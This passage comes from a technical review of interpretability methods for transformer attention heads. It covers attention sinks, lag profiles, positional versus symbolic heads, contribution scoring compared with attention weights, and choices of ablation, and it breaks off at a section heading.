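It is therefore best to remove the sink before correcting for the edge. This means identifying the columns that receive heavy weight from most later steps, reporting their total share, and computing the profile from the remaining weight. The remainder should be pooled over all steps before it is rescaled, because rescaling each step separately would make a step with 99% of its weight on the sink count as much as any other, even though only 1% of its weight remains. Adding neutral text at the front of the input helps check whether a suspected sink is actually a long-lag preference. A sink will tend to move to the new first token, while a head with a fixed lag will keep attending to the same distance.

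The usual explanation for sinks is that the softmax forces the weights to add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its weight somewhere. The first token is a convenient place because every later step can attend to it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) notes that it is also unusual because no other token changes its representation through attention. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a design that fits this explanation, in which a gate on the head's output allows the head to contribute nothing and so removes the need for a sink.

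Other work starts from the causal mask. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that each token's context converges towards the first token as attention layers are added, and that a narrower attention window weakens the effect. Chowdhury finds a similar concentration in untrained networks and concludes that geometry produces sinks before training uses them. These results may explain why early tokens have so much influence over a whole deep network, but not the stripes in a single head. In Chowdhury's model, an untrained head gives the first token the same weight as any other, and the influence in a one-layer network is flat, so training must add the stripe.

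Researchers also disagree about whether sinks are empty. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* contrasts the view that the sink is a null position with the view that the model stores information there and retrieves it later. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work supporting the second view, which finds that the sink holds structured, global information that affects the output. Either way, leaving the sink out of a profile changes only the measurement, while removing it from the model can severely harm its predictions. When Xiao and colleagues, who named the phenomenon, let the first few tokens drop out of a sliding window, perplexity rose by orders of magnitude. Keeping four initial tokens brought it back down.

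Sinks can also appear after the first token. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that in diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many passes, sinks move between passes and often fall on mask or whitespace tokens. Excluding only the first column would miss these, so the search for sinks has to cover every column.

### Lags that depend on content

Averaging can also hide a precise preference. Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, trained a 12-layer transformer with one head per layer on a task in which the model has to look back the number of steps given by a number token, such as six steps from a "6". Several heads learned to do this. The numbers run from 1 to 16, so if all were equally common, an ideal head would have an average weight of 1/16 at each lag from 1 to 16. Its profile would look like that of a head that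 spreads its weight evenly over the last 16 steps, although it attends to exactly one step from each number.

The two heads differ in how widely they spread their weight at each step. The largest weight is close to 1 for the number-reading head and 1/16 for the even-spreading head. Splitting the profile by the current token shows more detail, with a sharp peak at lag 2 for the "2" tokens and another at lag 6 for the "6" tokens. For other data, one can split by the type of event at the current step or by the distance to the last event. Heads whose lag depends on context are common enough to need their own tests.

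Reducing the resolution of a heatmap has a similar effect. If an image shows 4,096 steps in 512 pixels, each pixel averages a block of 8 × 8 weights. A single weight of 1 at a long, content-dependent lag shrinks to 1/64, or 0.016, which is too faint to see on most colour scales. A perfect previous-token head has seven of its weights in each block on the diagonal, so those blocks show 7/64, or 0.11, and its lag of 1 is hard to tell from a lag of 0 or 3. Taking the maximum of each block instead of the mean preserves the largest weight but still blurs the lag. The profile should always come from the full matrix, even if the figure uses a reduced one.

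### Absolute position mistaken for lag

A head can attend more to recent steps without any information about distance. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) finds a term in GPT-2's attention scores that rises roughly linearly with the absolute position of the token attended to. Because the causal mask blocks attention to anything after the current step, the latest positions a head can attend to are also the nearest, so this term favours recent steps.

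If the rise is exactly linear, no measurement of the weights can separate the two descriptions. A score that rises by m per position is m × j = m × i − m × L. The m × i part is the same for every step the head can attend to, so it cancels in the softmax and leaves the lag penalty that ALiBi uses. If the rise levels off or fluctuates, the weights can distinguish the two descriptions, because the same lag then gets a different weight at different places in the sequence. One can check for this by computing the profile separately for early, middle and late steps, or by placing the same passage at several starting positions.

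A more basic mistake is to measure only from the last step. If every input has n steps and every measurement starts at step n, lag L is always position n − L, so we can't tell a head with a fixed lag from one with a fixed position. If we measure from many steps instead, we can plot the position of the largest weight against the current step. The plot rises by one per step for a fixed lag and stays flat for a fixed position.

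### Testing position against content

A peak can also come from regularities in the data. In English, an article usually comes one or two words before its noun, so a head that attends to articles would have a peak at short lags even if distance had no effect on its attention. Running the head on random tokens without repeats, or on the original tokens in shuffled order, removes this regularity. If the peak remains, the head is responding to position, and if it disappears, the peak depended on content or on the order of the text.

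Cheng and colleagues ran this test on heads with diagonal bands in Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct. In the Qwen model, they found some heads with bands at lags 0, 1 and 2 and others with bands beyond lag 500. The bands persisted on random prompts because each head's queries are nearly parallel to one another, and so are its keys, so a token's identity hardly affects the score. The sizes A and phases φ of the rotary waves A cos(ωL + φ) are almost constant across tokens. A single time profile therefore fairly summarizes what such a head does on most inputs.

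Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, use the shuffle to score how positional and how symbolic a head is. They divide the prompt into blocks and record the head's average weight on each block before and after swapping two of them. A positional head keeps its weight at the same location after the swap, while a symbolic head's weight moves with the content. The positional score is the cosine similarity between the two blocks' weights before and after the swap, matched by location. The symbolic score is the same similarity with the original two weights in reverse order. Both scores are averages over many swaps, with more emphasis on swaps between blocks of very different weight.

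For example, suppose two blocks have average weights of 0.6 and 0.1. If the weights stay at 0.6 and 0.1 after the swap, the positional score is 1 and the symbolic score is 0.32, so a purely positional head doesn't score 0 on the symbolic scale. If the weights become 0.1 and 0.6 instead, the two scores are reversed. If both weights are 0.1 before and after the swap, both scores are 1. Urrutia and colleagues prove in general that a head can be close to both positional and symbolic on an input only if its attention scores are nearly constant there, so that it spreads its weight almost evenly.

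They applied the method to Gemma-2-2b-it, with a prompt that lists 256 people and their favourite colours and then asks about one person. Early layers scored as more positional and late layers as more symbolic. Symbolic behaviour dominated for questions about the first block of the prompt, but gradually gave way to positional behaviour for questions about later blocks.

A high positional score doesn't establish that a head has a fixed lag. The method measures from the last token, so it can't distinguish lag from absolute position. It also moves only the content that the head attends to and leaves the current token unchanged. The number-reading heads in the 2026 experiment count as positional because the content of earlier steps doesn't affect where they attend, but their lag changes with the current number. In Urrutia and colleagues' construction of such a head, all the keys are identical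 and each number's query encodes a different distance.

A symbolic head, by contrast, has no lag of its own, and its time profile shows only where matching content tends to occur in the data. An event monitor restricted to the recent past would have to combine positional and symbolic behaviour. For example, Urrutia and colleagues prove that in a simple one-layer model, a head that finds the most recent occurrence of a repeated symbol can't be purely positional or purely symbolic.

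The 2026 paper also tracks how the two behaviours develop during training. Untrained heads score high on both scales, as expected of heads that spread their weight evenly. Urrutia and colleagues found that accuracy reached its maximum only once the heads had become clearly positional or clearly symbolic. The number task needed both kinds, and the model learned to make one jump first, then two, three and four, as more positional heads appeared. A matching task, in which letters indicate which earlier pair to find, needed only symbolic heads, and the model learned all numbers of jumps at nearly the same time, when the last required head emerged in the final layer. These results show an association between head type and accuracy in a model built to be easy to interpret, and layers with many heads may divide the work differently.

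Longer inputs also affect the two kinds of head differently. In the paper's idealised number-reading head, the gap between the highest score and the next highest is at most 2π²/n² on inputs of n steps, or about 0.07 at 17 steps and 0.002 at 100. The head therefore singles out one lag less clearly as the input grows. The trained models followed this pattern. Their accuracy on the letter task stayed above 90% on inputs of up to 850 tokens, about 50 times the training length, but they barely generalised on the number task. GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, tested without reasoning, also did worse on a one-jump number task than on its letter equivalent. At 100 tokens, their accuracy was below 0.1 for numbers and above 0.65 for letters. The tests on these three models measured only their answers, so the results are consistent with the explanation but don't show which heads were responsible.

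### Lag-recall curves in GPT-2 models

*Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues, 2025) borrowed a method from research on human memory. When people recall a list in any order, they tend to follow one item with another that was near it on the list. Psychologists measure this with a lag-conditional recall curve, which plots the probability of recalling an item next against its distance on the list from the last one recalled. Mistry and colleagues replaced recall probability with a head's attention scores and followed the curves through training.

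They trained GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, and GPT-2 medium, which has 384, on a Wikipedia dataset of 117 million tokens. They also trained the small model on web text samples of about 1 billion and 10 billion tokens. The test prompt was the 500 most frequent tokens in random order, followed by the same 500 in the same order. For each token in the repeat, they recorded the scores for the first copy and averaged the results over ten random orders. The design removes most effects of meaning and grammar, and avoids the causal edge because every measured step can attend to the whole first copy.

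Lag is measured from the token's earlier occurrence, as in the experiment by Bajaj and colleagues. Lag +1, where an induction head's attention would peak, is 499 steps behind the current token, and higher lags are closer to it.

To measure how quickly the scores fall away from this peak, the study used four steps:

1. Keep only heads whose score is highest at lag +1 among the lags from −10 to +10.
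2. Leave out lags −50 to +50 and fit a straight line to the rest. Its slope measures the head's preference for recent tokens.
3. Subtract the line from the whole curve.
4. Fit a e^(−t/τ) to the positive lags t, where a is the height and τ the time constant.

On the Wikipedia data, the averages for the selected heads in GPT-2 small changed as follows:

| Training iteration | Heads selected | Time constant τ, in tokens | Recency slope per token | Induction score |
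|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.0007 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0007 |
| 500 | 3 | 6.4 | 0.0001 | 0.0006 |
| 1,000 | 19 | 5 | 0.0015 | 0.0012 |
| 2,000 | 16 | 6.4 | 0.0018 | 0.0019 |
| 3,000 | 19 | 3.2 | 0.0032 | 0.0015 |
| 4,000 | 20 | 3.1 | 0.0029 | 0.0024 |

The induction score is the share of attention weight that falls on the token after the earlier occurrence. It starts at (H_1000 − H_500)/1000 = 0.0007, the score of a head that spreads its attention evenly on this prompt, and the final average is about three and a half times that. In the models trained on web text, the score rose much further, to 0.016 with 1 billion tokens and 0.05 with 10 billion. The paper's text states that the number of induction heads didn't change during training, but its table shows a rise from 4 to 20.

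After training, heads near the input mostly favoured the start of the list or recent tokens, while heads near the output favoured recent tokens and also had a peak around the earlier occurrence. Most time constants lay between 2 and 4 tokens, though a few were much longer. In GPT-2 medium, the time constant averaged 12.1 tokens over 45 selected heads. When Mistry and colleagues varied the strength of the position signal in GPT-2 small, the average time constant ranged from 2.0 to 34.1 tokens. Perplexity stayed between 19.7 and 19.8, so overall performance did little to constrain the shape of these curves.

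They conclude that transformers, unlike people, don't retrieve a broad stretch of context around a repeated item. The selection rule greatly weakens this conclusion. A head that retrieved a broad stretch would have a nearly flat curve between −10 and +10, and it would pass the first step only if a small fluctuation put its maximum at +1. A head that peaked at +4 or −2 would never pass. The study thus gives no time constant for 124 of the 144 heads in the small model. It also gives none for the models trained on web text, because their curves were too irregular for the straight-line correction. The finding of 2 to 4 tokens describes how sharply induction-like heads focus and can't be generalized to how far GPT-2's heads reach.

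Some heads will also pass the rule by chance. If all 21 lags were equally likely, about 7 of 144 heads would have their maximum at +1. The untrained model had 4 such heads and the model without a position signal had 6, so the second model's average time constant of 29.1 may not describe induction heads at all.

Even for the selected heads, τ isn't the decay constant of the attention weights. Many of the plotted values are far above 1, so they appear to be pre-softmax scores, which the softmax exponentiates. With a = 3 and τ = 3.1, the fitted score falls by 28% from lag +1 to lag +2, but the extra weight it produces falls by about half. If these are the scores that enter the softmax, the final recency slope of 0.0029 works like an ALiBi penalty with a half-life of about 240 steps. The same heads would then have a narrow peak about 500 steps back and a slow decay over hundreds of steps, so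 a report that calls them "short-lag" or "long-lag" would also need to state where the lag starts.

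## Why attention weight is not the amount of information moved

At step i, a head adds Σ_j a_ij W_O W_V x_j to the running state. Its time profile measures only the weight a_ij in each term. It leaves out how large the copied vector is, where the vector's content came from, and whether it affects the output under study. Any of these can make a head with a short-lag profile contribute mainly long-lag information, or the reverse.

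### Weight times value

If a head puts 0.9 of its weight one step back and 0.1 forty steps back, the distant step can still contribute more to the head's output when its projected value W_O W_V x_j is much longer.

| | Lag 1 | Lag 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Length of projected value | 0.1 | 5 |
| Length of contribution | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Share of total length | 15% | 85% |

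The head's average lag is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 40 = 4.9 steps when weighted by attention, but (0.09 × 1 + 0.5 × 40) / 0.59, or about 34 steps, when weighted by the length of each contribution. The head would look short-lag on a heatmap, even though most of what it adds comes from 40 steps back. Attention sinks often show the opposite mismatch, with a large weight on a small value.

We can build a contribution profile the same way as a time profile, using the length of a_ij W_O W_V x_j instead of the weight. Length is still not the same as information, for two reasons. First, contributions can cancel. Two contributions of length 0.5 that point in opposite directions add up to zero. Second, part of the projected value may be the same at every step. If W_O W_V x_j = c + d_j, the head's output is c + Σ_j a_ij d_j, because the weights add up to 1. The shared part c is in the output whichever steps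 the head attends to, so it carries no information about any particular step. It is therefore best to subtract the average projected value before measuring lengths.

### What a position holds after the first layer

Because later heads read what earlier heads have written, a head that looks one step back may pick up something from much further away.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, traced a case of this in Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's language models. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a middle-layer head attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The weight is 0.87, although the two words are unrelated.

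Luger and colleagues also tested the head on 185 sentences they wrote, each listing five cities as belonging to one country when one of them is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the attention weight from the country's name to the foreign city was higher than to any of the country's own cities. The head seems to link places that don't belong together.

To find out why the head attended to "a", they split the attention score into interactions between features, which are directions in the running state that represent recognisable content. The largest interaction was between an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambia feature in the key at "a". An earlier head had written Zambia features at "a" by attending from there back to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit and the only earlier token related to Zambia.

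Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the weight on "a" from 0.87 to 0.08, and replacing it with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, lowered it to 0.10. This fits the explanation, since Zambia doesn't clash with itself. With the other 51 African countries the median weight was 0.27, above 0.08 but far below 0.87, so something more specific about Ivory Coast must matter too. The swaps test only the query. Removing the earlier head's output at "a" would test more directly where the key's content came from.

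The later head's heatmap shows the distance from "Ivory" to "a" but not the longer distance to "chikumbuso", where the relevant content originated.

In this example the imported content changed where the head attended, but a head can also copy imported content. Suppose a first-layer head at step i − 1 puts 0.8 of its weight 30 steps further back, and a second-layer head at step i puts 0.9 of its weight on step i − 1. The second head's own attention map shows 0.9 at lag 1, while multiplying the weights along the path gives 0.72 at lag 31. Whether the second head passes on the token at step i − 1 or the content imported from step i − 31 depends on its value-output matrices.

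Attention rollout estimates such paths by multiplying the attention maps of successive layers. It treats weights as amounts, so it has the same problem with value size as a single map. A more reliable check is to change the distant event while keeping the nearby tokens and the head's attention weights fixed. If the head's contribution from lag 1 changes, that contribution carries information from further back.

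### Whether the copied vector affects the output

A language model scores each possible next token y by taking the dot product of the final running state with a vector u_y for that token. Leaving aside the normalisation before this last step, step j contributes directly to the score of y, through one head, the amount

φ_ij = u_y · (a_ij W_O W_V x_j)

For a forecasting model with a linear output layer, that layer's weights take the place of u_y.

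In the example above, let u_y have length 1. If the contribution from lag 1 points exactly along u_y, it raises the score of y by 0.09. If the contribution from lag 40 is at right angles to u_y, it adds nothing directly, even though it is more than five times as long. For another token, the reverse could be true. A claim about which lags a head draws on therefore has to specify the output.

Averaging φ along the diagonals gives a time profile for that output. Values can be negative where the head lowers the token's score, so a head can strongly affect an output by suppressing it. The profile should keep the sign, because positive and negative contributions can average to nearly zero, which hides both.

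### The debate over attention as explanation

In 2019, several papers disputed whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Their experiments mostly used text classifiers with one or two attention layers on top of an encoder, a much simpler setting than a transformer with hundreds of heads.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, worked mainly with a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and then takes an attention-weighted average of its states. They ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by gradient, which measures how much the prediction responds to a small change in each word. On IMDB film reviews, the average rank correlation was 0.37, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. This is equivalent to the two rankings agreeing on the order of about two-thirds of word pairs. Across the text classification datasets,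 the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. Gradients matched the effect of deleting each word more closely than attention weights did.

Jain and Wallace replaced the attention weights and left the rest of the model unchanged. In one negative review, the model attended mainly to "waste" and gave a score of 0.01, meaning strongly negative. They found another set of weights, centred on "was", that gave the same score. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the score by a median of 0.006. They concluded that a map of the weights shouldn't be presented as the reason for a prediction.

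When Jain and Wallace used an encoder that processes each word separately in the same paper, the correlation with gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 on the classification datasets. Mixing is a likely explanation. In the recurrent network, the state at "was" also contains information about its neighbours, so attending to "was" can deliver much of what attending to "waste" would, which can't happen when words are processed separately. However, the two encoders also differ in other ways that could explain the rise.

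In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested the narrower question of whether weights correctly rank the importance of the inputs to the attention layer itself. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the classifier changed its decision. In their main model, the last attention layer usually covers ten or fewer sentences. In 8% to 12% of cases, depending on the dataset, removing the top-weighted sentence changed the decision but removing a random other sentence did not. The reverse happened in about 1% to 3% of cases, and in 84% to 90% neither removal changed the decision. The top-weighted sentence was therefore more important than a random one on average, but the decision usually did not depend on it.

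Serrano and Smith also removed items one after another until the model's decision changed. Removing items in order of attention weight usually took fewer removals than removing them in random order. But for ten of the 16 models with encoders, ranking items by gradient found a smaller set that changed the decision than ranking by attention did on more than half of the texts. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

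The gradient in that ranking is taken with respect to each attention weight. Since the weight multiplies a vector, the gradient measures how much that vector would shift the decision per unit of weight, so it reflects the vector's size and direction, which the weight leaves out. Multiplying the gradient by the weight gives roughly the same quantity as φ. This product often did slightly better than the gradient alone, and both far outperformed the weights.

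In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to how Jain and Wallace had made their alternative weights. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the parameters that compute them and searched for a new set for each text. In a trained model, the same parameters produce the weights for every text, so the weights can't be set independently for each one. The weights centred on "was" show that the prediction doesn't require attention to "waste", but not that a normally trained model could produce such weights, or that the original weights had no part in the original prediction.

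Kadem and Zheng credit Wiegreffe and Pinter with separating plausibility (whether an explanation makes sense to people) from faithfulness (whether it matches what the model actually does). They say Jacovi and Goldberg then turned faithfulness into tests in 2020. Under these tests, removing the parts an explanation marks as important should hurt performance, removing the others should not, and equivalent models should get the same explanation. Kadem and Zheng point out that the tests assume each part matters independently of the rest, which is often false in networks.

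*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) measured the length of each weighted, projected value vector in transformers, which accounts for value size as well as attention weight. In BERT, separator tokens received much of the attention but had small value vectors, so they contributed far less than their attention weights alone would indicate.

Attention weights are still informative given these results, but they support only limited conclusions. A weight is part of the head's computation, and a weight of exactly zero means the head copies nothing directly from that step. A large weight shows where the head could have copied something from. We need separate measurements to tell how much it copied and whether the output depended on what it copied.

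### Ranking heads by what they write

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) compares attention and contribution as ways to find retrieval heads, which fetch an answer from earlier in a long text. It uses the NoLiMa test, in which a model must answer a question using one relevant sentence hidden in a context of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The question may share no words with that sentence. The sentence appears at ten different depths, so a head that finds it has no fixed lag.

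An earlier method by Wu and colleagues credits a head when its largest weight falls inside the hidden sentence, on the same token that the model then produces. This works for literal copying, but on NoLiMa a head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" and raise the score of "Yuki", the name that the question asks for. The head gets no credit because the two tokens differ. Presumably an earlier layer had already brought the name to the position of "Eiffel Tower", which would make this a case of mixing as well. Under this method, the best head scored 0.97 on a literal copying test and 0.03 on NoLiMa.

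The new method, LOCOS, uses φ instead. At each step where the model produces a correct answer token, it does the following:

1. It adds up a head's φ over the n tokens of the hidden sentence.
2. It adds up φ over all N − n other tokens and multiplies the result by n / (N − n), so that both sums describe a stretch of the same length.
3. It subtracts the second sum from the first.

The head's score is the average difference over all such steps. In an illustrative case, a 12-token sentence in a 3,000-token text contributes 4.7, and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total. Scaled to 12 tokens, that total is 58.3 × 12 / 2,988 = 0.23, so the difference is about 4.5.

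Gema and colleagues then disabled the top-ranked heads on 800 other NoLiMa questions. They replaced each head's query with a fixed average, so that the current step's content no longer influenced where the head attended. They measured performance with ROUGE-L, which scores the generated text by the longest sequence of words it shares with the correct answer. On Qwen3-8B, the undisturbed model scored 0.401. Disabling the top 50 LOCOS heads lowered this to 0.000, while disabling 50 heads chosen by the best earlier attention-based score lowered it to 0.292. When they disabled random heads, the result stayed between 0.358 and 0.402.

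The comparison of 0.000 with 0.292 overstates how much the value-output half contributes, because LOCOS also differs from the earlier score in how it compares positions. Gema and colleagues therefore ran the same steps with a_ij in place of φ. Disabling the top 50 heads by this measure gave a result of 0.148 on Qwen3-8B, so using the same comparison for attention weights removes roughly half of the difference.

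The advantage of φ over this stronger attention score also varies by model. On Qwen3-32B, disabling 50 heads left 0.077 when the heads were chosen by φ and 0.346 when they were chosen by attention. Disabling the heads chosen by φ also did more damage on Gemma-3-12B, and the two methods were comparable on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. Attention did better on Gemma-3-27B, where disabling 20 heads left 0.118, compared with 0.369 for φ. But φ was more consistent across models, as disabling its top 50 heads brought all six to about 0.1 or below.

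On two other long-text tasks, the results were again strongest for the Qwen3 models. MuSiQue requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and BABILong involves tracking objects through a story. Disabling the same 50 heads in Qwen3-8B cut accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong. Across six models and two tasks, disabling LOCOS heads caused the largest drop in six of the twelve combinations. On MuSiQue, disabling heads chosen by the earlier attention score reduced accuracy more in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1. Gema and colleagues suggest that MuSiQue needs literal as well as non-literal retrieval.

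If heads are chosen because they raise the answer's score, finding that the answer suffers without them may be circular. To address this, Gema and colleagues disabled the 50 heads with the most negative scores, and performance stayed near normal. They describe these heads as raising the answer's score mainly from outside the hidden sentence, but a head also gets a negative score if it attends to the hidden sentence and lowers the answer's score from there. Disabling such a head wouldn't be expected to hurt performance, which weakens the control. Factual recall and arithmetic stayed near normal without the top heads, which is better evidence that those heads specialise in retrieval.

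A more basic limit is that φ counts only the direct path from a head to the output, so it misses what a head contributes through later layers. For example, a previous-token head may have little direct effect on the next token's score even when an induction head depends on it. Ranking heads by φ alone could therefore make short-lag heads look unimportant when they support long-lag retrieval.

Gema and colleagues checked their ranking against activation patching, which copies one head's activity from a run with the hidden sentence into a run without it and measures the effect on the answer, including effects through later layers. The two top-ten lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B, although most heads on both lists were in late layers. They treat the LOCOS heads as important collectively and don't claim that each one is necessary.

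The same calculation can test a claim about lags, with a range of lags in place of the hidden sentence. A head said to use the last ten steps should contribute more to the relevant output from those steps than from an equal number of earlier ones. If it doesn't, its short-lag heatmap is weak evidence that it uses recent steps.

### From displayed heads to a claim about mechanism

Francis and Darr (2025), in *Interpretable AI for Time-Series*, combine a convolutional network with a transformer to classify heart recordings and predict household energy use. They show attention maps from two heads, one in an early layer that attends to neighbouring time steps and one in a late layer that connects distant ones. They conclude from these maps that the transformer "effectively decouples short-term and long-term dependencies".

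The maps support a claim about where the displayed heads attend on the displayed data. "Decouples" is a stronger claim, because it means that separate parts of the model handle short-term and long-term dependencies. That separation may fail if early heads have already gathered information from neighbouring steps, because a late head that attends to a distant step can then collect a summary of that step's neighbourhood. The late head would be carrying short-term information over a long distance, which combines the two kinds of dependency in one head. The later layers also use sparse attention, which restricts the positions a head can attend to, so part of the contrast between early and late heads may come from the design.

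None of the paper's interventions tests this claim. In one, Francis and Darr masked the top 20% of regions in a heatmap that merges the two networks. Accuracy on heart recordings fell by 41.3%, compared with 28.5% when they used the convolutional network's map. This is evidence that the merged map marks useful parts of the input. But the transformer's share of that map comes from averaging over all heads and layers, which removes the differences between heads that the conclusion relies on. Their other comparisons remove or change whole branches, the attention mechanism or the method of merging, and none disables a single head or blocks a range of lags within one.

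Their synthetic dataset contains sharp spikes and gradual drifts, so it would suit such a test. If the model separates the two timescales, disabling the local heads should hurt spike detection much more than drift detection, and blocking long lags in the late heads should do the opposite.

Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026), in *CVTA*, test whether their model's attention weights are faithful. The model forecasts measurements taken at irregular intervals, such as a patient's heart rate and laboratory results. For each variable it keeps the latest value, the time since that value, and the recent slope, and it uses attention to combine the variables. They tested it on Physionet, a set of intensive-care records with 37 variables, by masking three variables at a time and rescaling the remaining weights. Masking the three variables with the highest weights raised the mean squared error by 0.0417, while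 masking the three with the lowest weights lowered it by about 0.00001.

The result is good evidence that the highly weighted variables matter more than the lowest-weighted ones. This model is a favourable case for reading weights, because it computes each variable's representation separately before attention combines them, much like the separate-word encoder in Jain and Wallace's comparison. But the test is easy to pass, because masking the top three removes much more weight than masking the bottom three, and the rescaling enlarges every remaining contribution. If the top three held 80% of the weight, the others would each count five times as much, which could itself increase the error. A comparison with a gradient ranking, as in Serrano and Smith's experiments, would show whether other variables matter more than those with the highest weights.

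CVTA also weights variables rather than lags, because it keeps only the latest value and slope of each variable. The test therefore doesn't support any claim about short-lag or long-lag heads. In a model with separate heads, though, one can use the same design by masking the lags that a head weights most in one run, masking other lags with the same total weight in another, and comparing the damage. Because the masked weight is equal, rescaling enlarges the remaining contributions by the same factor in both runs, so a difference in damage reflects what the head moved from the masked lags.

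## Testing a head by removing it

To test whether a model relies on a head, researchers disable the head, run the model again on the same inputs, and measure how much worse the answers get. The result depends partly on the head, but also on what they put in its place, how much of it they disable, and which inputs and control heads they use for comparison.

### What to put in the head's place

A head adds a vector to the running state at each step, so disabling it means replacing that vector with another. Zero ablation uses the zero vector. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on another input, picked at random. Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson (2024) introduced in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, uses the constant vector that gives the lowest loss.

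An invented example shows how much this choice matters. A head adds 3 to the running state if an event occurred in the last ten steps and 2 if none did. A later layer turns this number into a probability that the event occurred, which is 0.99 at 3, 0.5 at 2.5 and 0.01 at 2. Half the inputs contain an event.

| Replacement | Number the later layer receives | Average loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact head) | 3 or 2, correctly | 0.01 |
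| Mean | 2.5 | 0.69 |
| Optimal constant | 2.5 | 0.69 |
| Another input's output | 3 or 2, at random | 2.31 |
| Zero | 0 | Unpredictable |

Mean and resample ablation both remove all information about the event. The loss is more than three times as high under resampling because the later layer receives a strong but false signal about the event on half the inputs. Li and Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the insertion of misleading information "spoofing". Zero ablation can also mislead the later layer, because that layer never received a 0 in training. It also removes the 2 that the head adds on every input. If other parts of the model depend on that constant, the head will look important even for tasks unrelated to the event.

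Li and Janson compared the methods in GPT-2 small on sentences where the model has to supply the right one of two names. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. No constant or randomly drawn replacement can do less damage than the optimal constant, so they attribute the excess to spoofing. In practice, researchers search for the optimal constant. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps.

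Mean and optimal ablation can also hide an effect. If every input in the reference set contains the event, the invented head's mean is 3, and mean ablation changes nothing on inputs with an event. If 90% of the test inputs contain an event, optimal ablation can use a constant that signals "event", which gives the right answer 90% of the time. Both problems disappear when the event is present in half of the reference inputs and half of the test inputs.

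The choice between zero and mean ablation can change the conclusion about a head. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) examines heads that become important when a language model learns to reason at length. Under mean ablation, removing a set of these heads lowered performance from about 60 to about 50, and so did removing a set of heads from the base model, so the method barely separated the two groups. The paper uses zero ablation for its main results and interprets them only as evidence that the model needs the heads when it loses their whole output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation because zero is an arbitrary value for a model.

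For a claim about events, a better replacement is often the head's output on the same sequence with only the event removed or changed. This is counterfactual ablation, a form of activation patching. It preserves everything else the head contributes, so the damage reflects the event information alone. Li and Janson found that optimal ablation ranked components most like counterfactual ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. Where no matched sequence exists, the mean over a balanced set is a reasonable default, and reporting zero ablation beside it shows how much the result depends on the choice of replacement.

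### Which part of the head to remove

The code must first disable the intended head. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, each producing 64 numbers. The model joins the heads' outputs into a list of 768 numbers and multiplies it by the output matrix W_O, which mixes the heads together. To remove one head, the code must replace that head's 64 numbers before this multiplication. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed 64 numbers after the multiplication, which removes a slice of every head's contribution. On a word-copying task, the damage scores from this code correlated at only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

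Removing the whole head tests whether the model relies on it for anything. Narrower interventions test more specific claims:

| What the experimenter removes | What stays | What damage supports |
|---|---|---|
| Whole head | Nothing that varies with the input | The model relies on the head |
| Attention pattern | Values | The model relies on where the head attends |
| Values of chosen steps | Attention weights | The model relies on what the head copies from those steps |
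| Access to chosen lags | Weights and values at other lags | The model relies on what the head brings from those lags |

One can remove a head's attention pattern alone by making the head attend uniformly to every visible step or by giving it its average pattern over many inputs. Comparing the two replacements helps to separate a fixed lag from one that depends on content. A previous-token head has nearly the same pattern on every input, so substituting the average does little, while uniform attention destroys the preference for lag 1. An induction head loses its target either way. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports the same result from both replacements in 180 small transformers, as one would expect if the heads' effects came from content.

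*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) proposes value zeroing, which sets one token's value vector to zero in every head of a layer and measures how the other tokens' representations change. This leaves the layer's attention weights unchanged, whereas deleting the token from the input would change the queries and keys, and therefore the weights. But value zeroing alone can't separate lags, because zeroing the value vector at step 20 removes its contribution to both step 21 (lag 1) and step 80 (lag 60). A lag test has to zero the product of attention weight and value vector for particular pairs of steps.

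### Blocking short and long lags

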